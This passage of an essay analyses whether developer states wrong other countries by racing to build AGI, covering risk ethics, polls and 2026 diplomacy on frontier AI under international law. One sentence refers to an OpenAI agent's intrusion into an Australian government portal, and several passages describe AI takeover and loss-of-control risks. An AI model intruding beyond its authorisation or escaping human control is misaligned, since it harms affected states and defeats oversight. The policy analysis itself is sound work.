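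Benefits matter to fairness. Keating (2000), in *Distributive and Corrective Justice*, argues that accident law should pay more attention to sharing the burdens and benefits of risky activities fairly. If every person in an exposed state could expect to gain more than they risked, it would be harder to say that anyone had treated them badly. But a gambler who stakes a stranger's house and promises to split the winnings wrongs the stranger even if the odds are good, because the stranger might have refused the bet. Exposed states also have no means of enforcing a promise to share the gains from AGI, and most could do little if those gains stayed in California.

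### Users, suppliers and hosts

A developer state could object that exposed countries also take part in the AI industry. The strongest form of this objection draws on Fletcher's theory that drivers belong to a community of risk, in which each has to accept the ordinary dangers of the road from the others. The state could argue that Norway, where 45 per cent of people use AI, has joined a similar community. But drivers endanger one another, whereas a Norwegian who asks a chatbot for a recipe endangers nobody in California. She would also face the same risk of catastrophe if she gave up the chatbot, so her use of it means little as consent to that risk.

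The objection is stronger against countries that supply chips or host data centres. Taiwan earns a great deal from AI chips and has real leverage. A Gulf state can set conditions for the data centres on its soil, or refuse to have them. The more profit and influence a country has, the weaker its complaint, but most exposed states have little of either.

### If one state stops, another will build

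Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage. Morally, this could be meant as a justification or an excuse, and Fletcher explains why the difference matters. A justified act is right in the circumstances and gives the victim no claim, whereas an excused act is wrong but the person who did it can't fairly be blamed. One of his examples is a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, although a crowd of pedestrians was nearby.

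The race would justify building AGI only if stopping would not make the world safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that this condition holds. It describes several largely independent dangers: a takeover by an AGI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse of an obedient one, a gradual takeover, and an accumulation of smaller harms. If four such dangers each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or 3.9 per cent. Racing increases the total because competitors put speed ahead of precautions. Winning would not end the danger either, since an AGI that reliably pursued its makers' goals would remove only the first of these dangers. A supporter of the race could reply that a careful country should build AGI before a reckless one does. That may be true, but it is a better argument for keeping a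 modest lead than for going as fast as possible.

The race to build AGI excuses a government less than the gunman excused the driver, because governments have had years to act and can negotiate, while the driver had only seconds and nobody to negotiate with. A state would have a much better excuse if it had offered limits with proper inspections and been refused. But Fletcher held that excusing the person who created a risk does not cancel the victim's right.

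### The cost of waiting

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He meant deaths from car crashes, pandemics and other causes that AI might prevent, and he called blocking such AI a form of murder.

Andreessen is probably right that delaying AGI would cause deaths, but so would a catastrophe. Suppose that a year's delay caused five million extra deaths, another invented figure. Extinction would kill 8.30 billion people, so the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether delay makes AGI safer. If researchers can learn to control such systems only by building them, a year's delay might not reduce the risk at all, and Andreessen would be right that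 waiting causes more deaths than it prevents.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), which questions whether general intelligence is good for a species in the long run, argues that those who want to build AGI should have to show that the risks are manageable, though it does not conclude that governments should ban the work. Many of the people with the most to lose from delay live in poor countries, where treatable diseases kill far more people than in rich ones. That is a good reason to ask them before deciding, and Andreessen's argument does not give a few companies the right to decide for them.

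### The people of developer states

The factory example assumes that the town voted for the factory. Americans have never voted on AGI, and in the October 2026 poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent found it too slow. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports an earlier American poll in which 30 per cent said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34 per cent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it. Chinese citizens cannot vote their government out. Dividing the world into states that impose the risk and states that suffer it may therefore class many people as imposing a risk that they actually suffer.

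This objection is largely correct, but it adds to the number of people with a complaint without excusing those who impose the risk, most clearly the executives and investors behind the laboratories and the officials who could stop them. People who object also still differ in how much influence they have. An American can vote, campaign or write to a member of Congress, who has some reason to read the letter. A Kenyan cannot do any of this effectively, and a Chinese citizen's position is closer to the Kenyan's than to the American's.

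It seems best to treat the complaint as belonging to individuals, wherever they live. The developer state is still the right body to answer it, because nobody else has the power to regulate the companies. But according to Stanford HAI, only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest figure of any country surveyed.

### What people in different countries think

If people in exposed states willingly accepted the risk, the democratic complaint would lose much of its force. A September 2026 poll for Politico came fairly close to asking them. Vesti.az's *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству* reports the results from Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States:

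- Between 45 and 51 per cent in each country thought AI had gone far enough and wanted to slow it down to reduce the risks.
- Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted more powerful models for the sake of the benefits.
- Between 55 and 65 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and on average 12 per cent thought this almost inevitable.

Молотов (2026), in *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, says the largest group wants a pause, a stronger demand than a slowdown. Germany and Spain host none of the 200 best models that Microsoft ranked, yet opinion there can differ only slightly from opinion in the United States because the ranges are so narrow.

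The mood is different outside the West. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries. In 25 of them, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the research firm Public First. Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil, while Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. So people in countries that host the laboratories are often more worried than those who had no part in the decision to develop AGI.

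These results count against the claim that the developing world is united against AGI, but they don't show that it has accepted the danger. A Nigerian who expects AI to improve health care has not agreed to a 1 per cent chance of dying in an American AI accident. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports 51 per cent confidence in AI built for single tasks such as translation, and less once people hear terms such as "artificial general intelligence". Many people are also both hopeful and worried about AI. In the survey that Stanford HAI cites, 59 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and 52 per cent said such products made them nervous. A better poll would state a probability of catastrophe and a likely benefit, and ask whether people would let a foreign company take that chance on their behalf. Even if a majority said yes, they could not consent for everyone else.

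### Exclusion as the greater injustice

Part of the optimism in poorer countries comes from the hope that AI will bring growth, and some writers think missing out on it would be the greater injustice. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that new technology has often left the countries of the Global South more dependent on richer ones, and that AGI would worsen existing inequalities. It takes no position on whether AGI is near, since it finds the same effects in today's AI. Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, similarly argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that Western AI often suits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent reliant on foreign software.

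There is a serious moral argument for putting exclusion first, because poverty is killing people now and the danger from AGI is uncertain. In sub-Saharan Africa, roughly one child in 15 dies before the age of five. A parent there might reasonably care more about a technology that could prevent some of those deaths than about a small chance of a worldwide disaster. The main reply is that extinction is irreversible, whereas a country can recover from exclusion, at least in principle. That reply is persuasive if the risk is substantial, though it will seem insincere coming from rich countries that do nothing about the poverty.

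The two complaints have a common source. *The Compulsory Imaginary* draws on the Zimbabwean scholar Sabelo Ndlovu-Gatsheni to argue that the people whose futures AGI would change most are subject to plans they have no part in making. That is true whether the plans end in a catastrophe or in a boom they don't share in.

Reducing exclusion and reducing danger can still require conflicting policies. Helping every country build frontier AI would reduce exclusion but create more places where an accident could start. A freeze would reduce the danger but might preserve the lead of the countries already ahead. India made this charge about nuclear weapons in 1998, when Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, attacked a system under which five states kept their arsenals while telling the others to do without (*Against Nuclear Apartheid*). Limits on AGI would invite the same accusation unless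 they bound the leading laboratories first, gave other countries access to the safer uses of AI, and let those countries help set the rules.

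## The 2026 call for control of frontier AI and the American refusal

Governments' statements to one another are evidence of opinio juris, and governments made many such statements about frontier AI in the autumn of 2026. Between 21 September and 9 November, 22 leaders signed a joint appeal, the UN Security Council met on the subject, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and six governments signed a declaration in Paris. President Trump, meanwhile, rejected any global scheme to control AI. Much of this was about policy, so identifying the parts that concern the law takes close reading.

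### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway led the appeal. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 states and the European Commission. They include the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Singapore, Canada, Australia and Spain. The United States, China, France, Britain and India had not signed as of 21 September, though the call remained open to other leaders. Of the seven countries that Microsoft credits with the 200 best AI models, only Canada had signed.

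Nearly all the signatories therefore represent exposed states, but these are not typical of exposed states in general. Their 20 countries have about half a billion people, or 6 per cent of humanity. None is in Latin America, and none belongs to the UN's group of least developed countries. Only eight of the EU's 27 members signed for themselves, so the signature of the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, is weak evidence of what the other 19 believe. A few of the countries also have a stake in the industry. The United Arab Emirates invests heavily in AI, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines for producing chips.

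The signatories made three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators should have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
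3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

They also declared that AI "must be developed and used in line with international law". The word "developed" helps exposed states because it implies that international law already governs the training of a model, not just its use. But the signatories did not name any rule. They may have meant human rights law or the law of armed conflict, and nobody disputes that states should obey whatever law applies. They also did not claim that a state hosting frontier laboratories owes anything to the rest of the world.

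Norway, at least, could have made a legal argument, because its 2021 position on due diligence covers hazardous activities in general. It may have left this out to attract more signatures. Singapore and Canada both signed, and when they last stated a position, neither had decided whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace. Anthony Albanese signed the list of requests on behalf of Australia, even though the OpenAI agent's intrusion had just harmed his country and his office had known about it for two days when the Call appeared.

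The requests still resemble the duties in the river cases. Independent evaluation corresponds to an impact assessment, shared incident reports to notification, and a meeting at a capability threshold to consultation. Even if the Call shows no opinio juris, an exposed state could cite it as evidence of what a careful government does, because the ICJ held in its climate opinion that due diligence includes attention to current international standards, some of them non-binding. The state could rely on older authorities for the duty itself. The Call is weaker evidence than it could be, because testing before deployment would have missed the model that entered the Australian portal.

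Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the week's appeals in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* but thought they offered too few practical solutions. He called for licences before development as well as before release, liability for companies and their executives, a halt to AI that improves itself, and the exclusion of unsafe companies from national markets. Exposed states could exclude such companies without American or Chinese consent, and some of the Call's signatories have large, rich markets.

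### The General Assembly

AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual debate, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a review by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. Governments that mention AI may want chips, training courses or a treaty, and the count does not distinguish between them.

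The best-known speeches raised different concerns. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged the leading AI countries to be more open and to work towards a common framework for managing risk, with independent oversight. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a few companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN. He said failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea was more worried that the benefits would be unequal. Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use, but he also said France would join the race to build them.

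Lula came closest to making the exposed states' moral complaint. But in the remarks Xinhua quotes, he spoke about big technology companies and a failure to regulate, and did not claim that the United States or China is breaching a legal duty to Brazil.

Many smaller and poorer states have had few chances to take part in such discussions. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, cites a 2024 finding that 118 countries belonged to none of the major initiatives on AI governance, while seven developed countries belonged to all of them. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

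The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's failure to react to a practice can be evidence that it accepts the practice as law, but only if the state was in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. A developer state could therefore hardly argue that governments outside every major forum had accepted the risk by saying nothing.

### The Security Council

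France, which held the Council's presidency in September, called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd. The Center on International Cooperation describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that the subject fell within the Council's mandate to deal with threats to international peace because AI gives more people access to expertise they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

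The choice of forum matters because the Security Council can create duties for every UN member without waiting for customary law to form. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to adopt and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require developer states to supervise their laboratories, but the United States and China, as permanent members, could each veto it.

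Xinhua's Chinese report and the Associated Press story *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) show how far apart the five were.

| Permanent member | What its representative wanted |
|---|---|
| France | Capabilities that advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks; common rules and a global mechanism within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Governments that ensure safety and make companies transparent; a single set of global standards |
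| China | The UN as the main channel; a global framework with broad support and a larger role for developing countries |
| Russia | Human control of AI, through measures that each state decides for itself; talks only between governments and by consensus |
| United States | No pause and no new global governance structure; shared benefits for allies and partners |

In these accounts, governments either asked for rules, standards and cooperation or resisted them. None claimed that existing law obliges developer states to prevent AI from harming other countries. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, perhaps came nearest when he said that governments could not leave it to the companies "to prevent disaster from befalling the world". That implies a responsibility to regulate, which is how the no-harm rule reaches private companies, but he did not call it a legal duty. He promised to make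 AI central to the G20's work when Britain takes over the presidency in 2027.

China did speak of rights, but mainly about access to AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services, and he condemned exclusive "small circles" that force others to take sides. The criticism was presumably aimed at the United States, which restricts chip exports to China. According to Xinhua's longer account of the speech, Fu also called AI the common wealth of humanity and asked states to improve regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China initiated. An exposed state could welcome all of this, but Fu accepted no particular duty for Chinese laboratories.

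### The scientist and the company heads

Four outside speakers briefed the Council, and some went further than the governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. He told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

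His panel is AI's closest equivalent to the IPCC, but its members serve as individual experts and governments do not approve its findings, so a state could dispute them in court more easily than the IPCC's. The word "imminent" would still help a claimant seeking an interim order from the ICJ, because such an order requires an imminent risk, though the judges would want evidence about specific training runs.

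Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the company heads' proposals. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, which is more than the ICJ has generally demanded of states. He also wanted common standards and fast incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed ways to verify commitments and a system for notifying states of globally important incidents.

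Amodei said that AI, if managed badly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman warned of losing control of the future. An American representative took part in the same meeting, so the United States could no longer credibly tell a court that it had no reason to investigate.

Unlike the others, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face thought the main danger was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", including the gap between a few countries and the rest of the world. He meant unequal possession of the technology, whereas the no-harm argument is about unequal control over a shared risk. His remedy was more open-source AI, which would give exposed states more capability but could also make dangerous systems harder to contain.

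### What the United States refused

President Trump had already told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI and would encourage the technology instead of restraining it, as Xinhua reports. At the Council the next day, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that worries about control were no reason to pause development. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

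*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States had already opposed all multilateral governance of AI at a Security Council debate in September 2025. In March 2024, however, the United States led a General Assembly resolution, which passed without a vote, calling on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law.

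In these statements, the Trump administration rejected international institutions and controls but did not deny that a state must take care to prevent serious harm to others. A government can accept that duty and still insist on carrying it out through its own laws, just as it can refuse foreign inspectors at a chemical plant while agreeing that the plant must not poison its neighbours. Trump even said that the United States would watch the technology closely and keep its lead safely and responsibly. His statement is too vague to be a binding promise under the ICJ's 1974 ruling on French nuclear tests, but he was hardly claiming that the United States is free of any duty.

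In practice, the distinction is less reassuring for exposed states. A state that rejected every common standard and had none of its own would struggle to show due diligence, so its refusal could become evidence of a breach rather than a defence.

### The US–China incident channel

Two days after the Council meeting, at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced an arrangement with China. It consists of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials had earlier discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warnings.

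*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the Chinese text refers to AI and the American one to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. This difference could cause trouble if the two governments ever disagreed about whether the arrangement covered an accident with a fairly ordinary model.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reports that by mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after a warning. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, expected either side to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models. He also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release, a subject the Chinese summary left out. ABC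 News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps towards cooperation were important.

The two governments' statements contain no legal obligation to warn. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1971, signing a treaty that required each to notify the other immediately of certain nuclear accidents. The AI channel also leaves out every other exposed state. If an American model caused an accident abroad, Washington might tell Beijing within hours, while officials in Canberra or Nairobi might have to wait for the company to email them.

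Still, the arrangement helps exposed states in one respect. Neither leading developer state could easily argue that notifying other countries is impracticable, because the arrangement shows that both think they can exchange warnings about AI without giving away too much. It does not show that they think the law requires notification, since each has an obvious interest in preventing the other from mistaking an accident for an attack.

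### The Paris declaration

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments that signed in November: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. All except France had signed the Call for Control. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, as did four civil society groups. Google and Meta were not on the list of 9 November.

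The signatories stated that frontier models "transcend national borders in their development, deployment and impact" and that the risks are "inherently global". This helps exposed states because France and Canada, which have frontier developers of their own, accepted that the danger crosses borders. But the signatories also called protection a "collective responsibility" and said that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, whereas the no-harm rule gives each state a duty concerning activities under its own jurisdiction or control. A developer state could quote the Paris wording to argue that, because everyone is responsible, it has no special responsibility.

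The commitments have more substance. The signatories agreed to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models, including for loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive findings. They affirmed that each actor is responsible according to its role. They also committed to comply strictly with safety standards throughout a model's life cycle, with oversight by national authorities and independent evaluation. This would cover training, which the Call's request for testing before deployment might not. But national authorities establish or recognise the standards, so a company in a country with weak standards would have promised rather little.

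The companies' signatures do not count towards customary international law, which depends on states, but they make it harder for the American government to claim that independent evaluation or incident reporting would be an intolerable burden on its industry.

### What the diplomacy adds to custom

Twenty-one states put their names to the Call, the Paris declaration or both, far fewer than the 141 that voted to back the ICJ's climate opinion or the 81 whose regional organisations call due diligence binding in cyberspace. Repeated appeals could still build opinio juris if more governments joined and began to describe their requests as duties. Otherwise, more appeals might be counterproductive. Britain already cites the voluntary cyber norm to argue against a binding duty, and a developer state could make the same argument about AI after a decade of polite requests.

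Custom also needs general practice. In its 1969 judgment on dividing the North Sea seabed, the ICJ said this practice should be "extensive and virtually uniform" and include the states "whose interests are specially affected". The United States could claim that status because it hosts most of the industry, and the exposed states could claim it because their people might die. The court would probably be as reluctant to find a new customary rule on AI against open American opposition as it was to find a complete ban on nuclear weapons in 1996.

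The United States might also claim the exemption for states that persistently object to a customary rule while it forms. The standard example is a 1951 case in which the ICJ held that a supposed ten-mile limit on the width of bays did not apply to Norway, because Norway had always resisted applying it to its own coast. American statements from September 2025 onwards could support a similar exemption from a future duty to accept international standards or inspections for AI. The exemption would cover only the United States, so China could not rely on it.

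In its statements, the United States objected only to global governance, so they would do much less against the no-harm rule, which it affirmed in 1972. The American government would have to argue that applying the no-harm rule to AI amounts to making a new rule. If the rule is a single general duty, the refusal came too late, but if each kind of danger needs its own rule, the refusal is strong evidence that no rule on AI has formed.

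An exposed state could put a legal view on record without waiting for the next joint declaration. It could send a diplomatic note, or say at the UN dialogue in May 2027 that the duty of prevention covers frontier AI. A General Assembly request for an ICJ advisory opinion would go further, because the court would invite every government to answer the legal question directly, as it did after Vanuatu's climate request.

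A request would also carry risks. The judges might confine the rule to environmental or physical harm, and the United States could turn its general hostility to global governance into a precise legal objection. The climate opinion took almost 28 months from the Assembly's request to the Court's answer, long enough for developers to release several new generations of frontier models.
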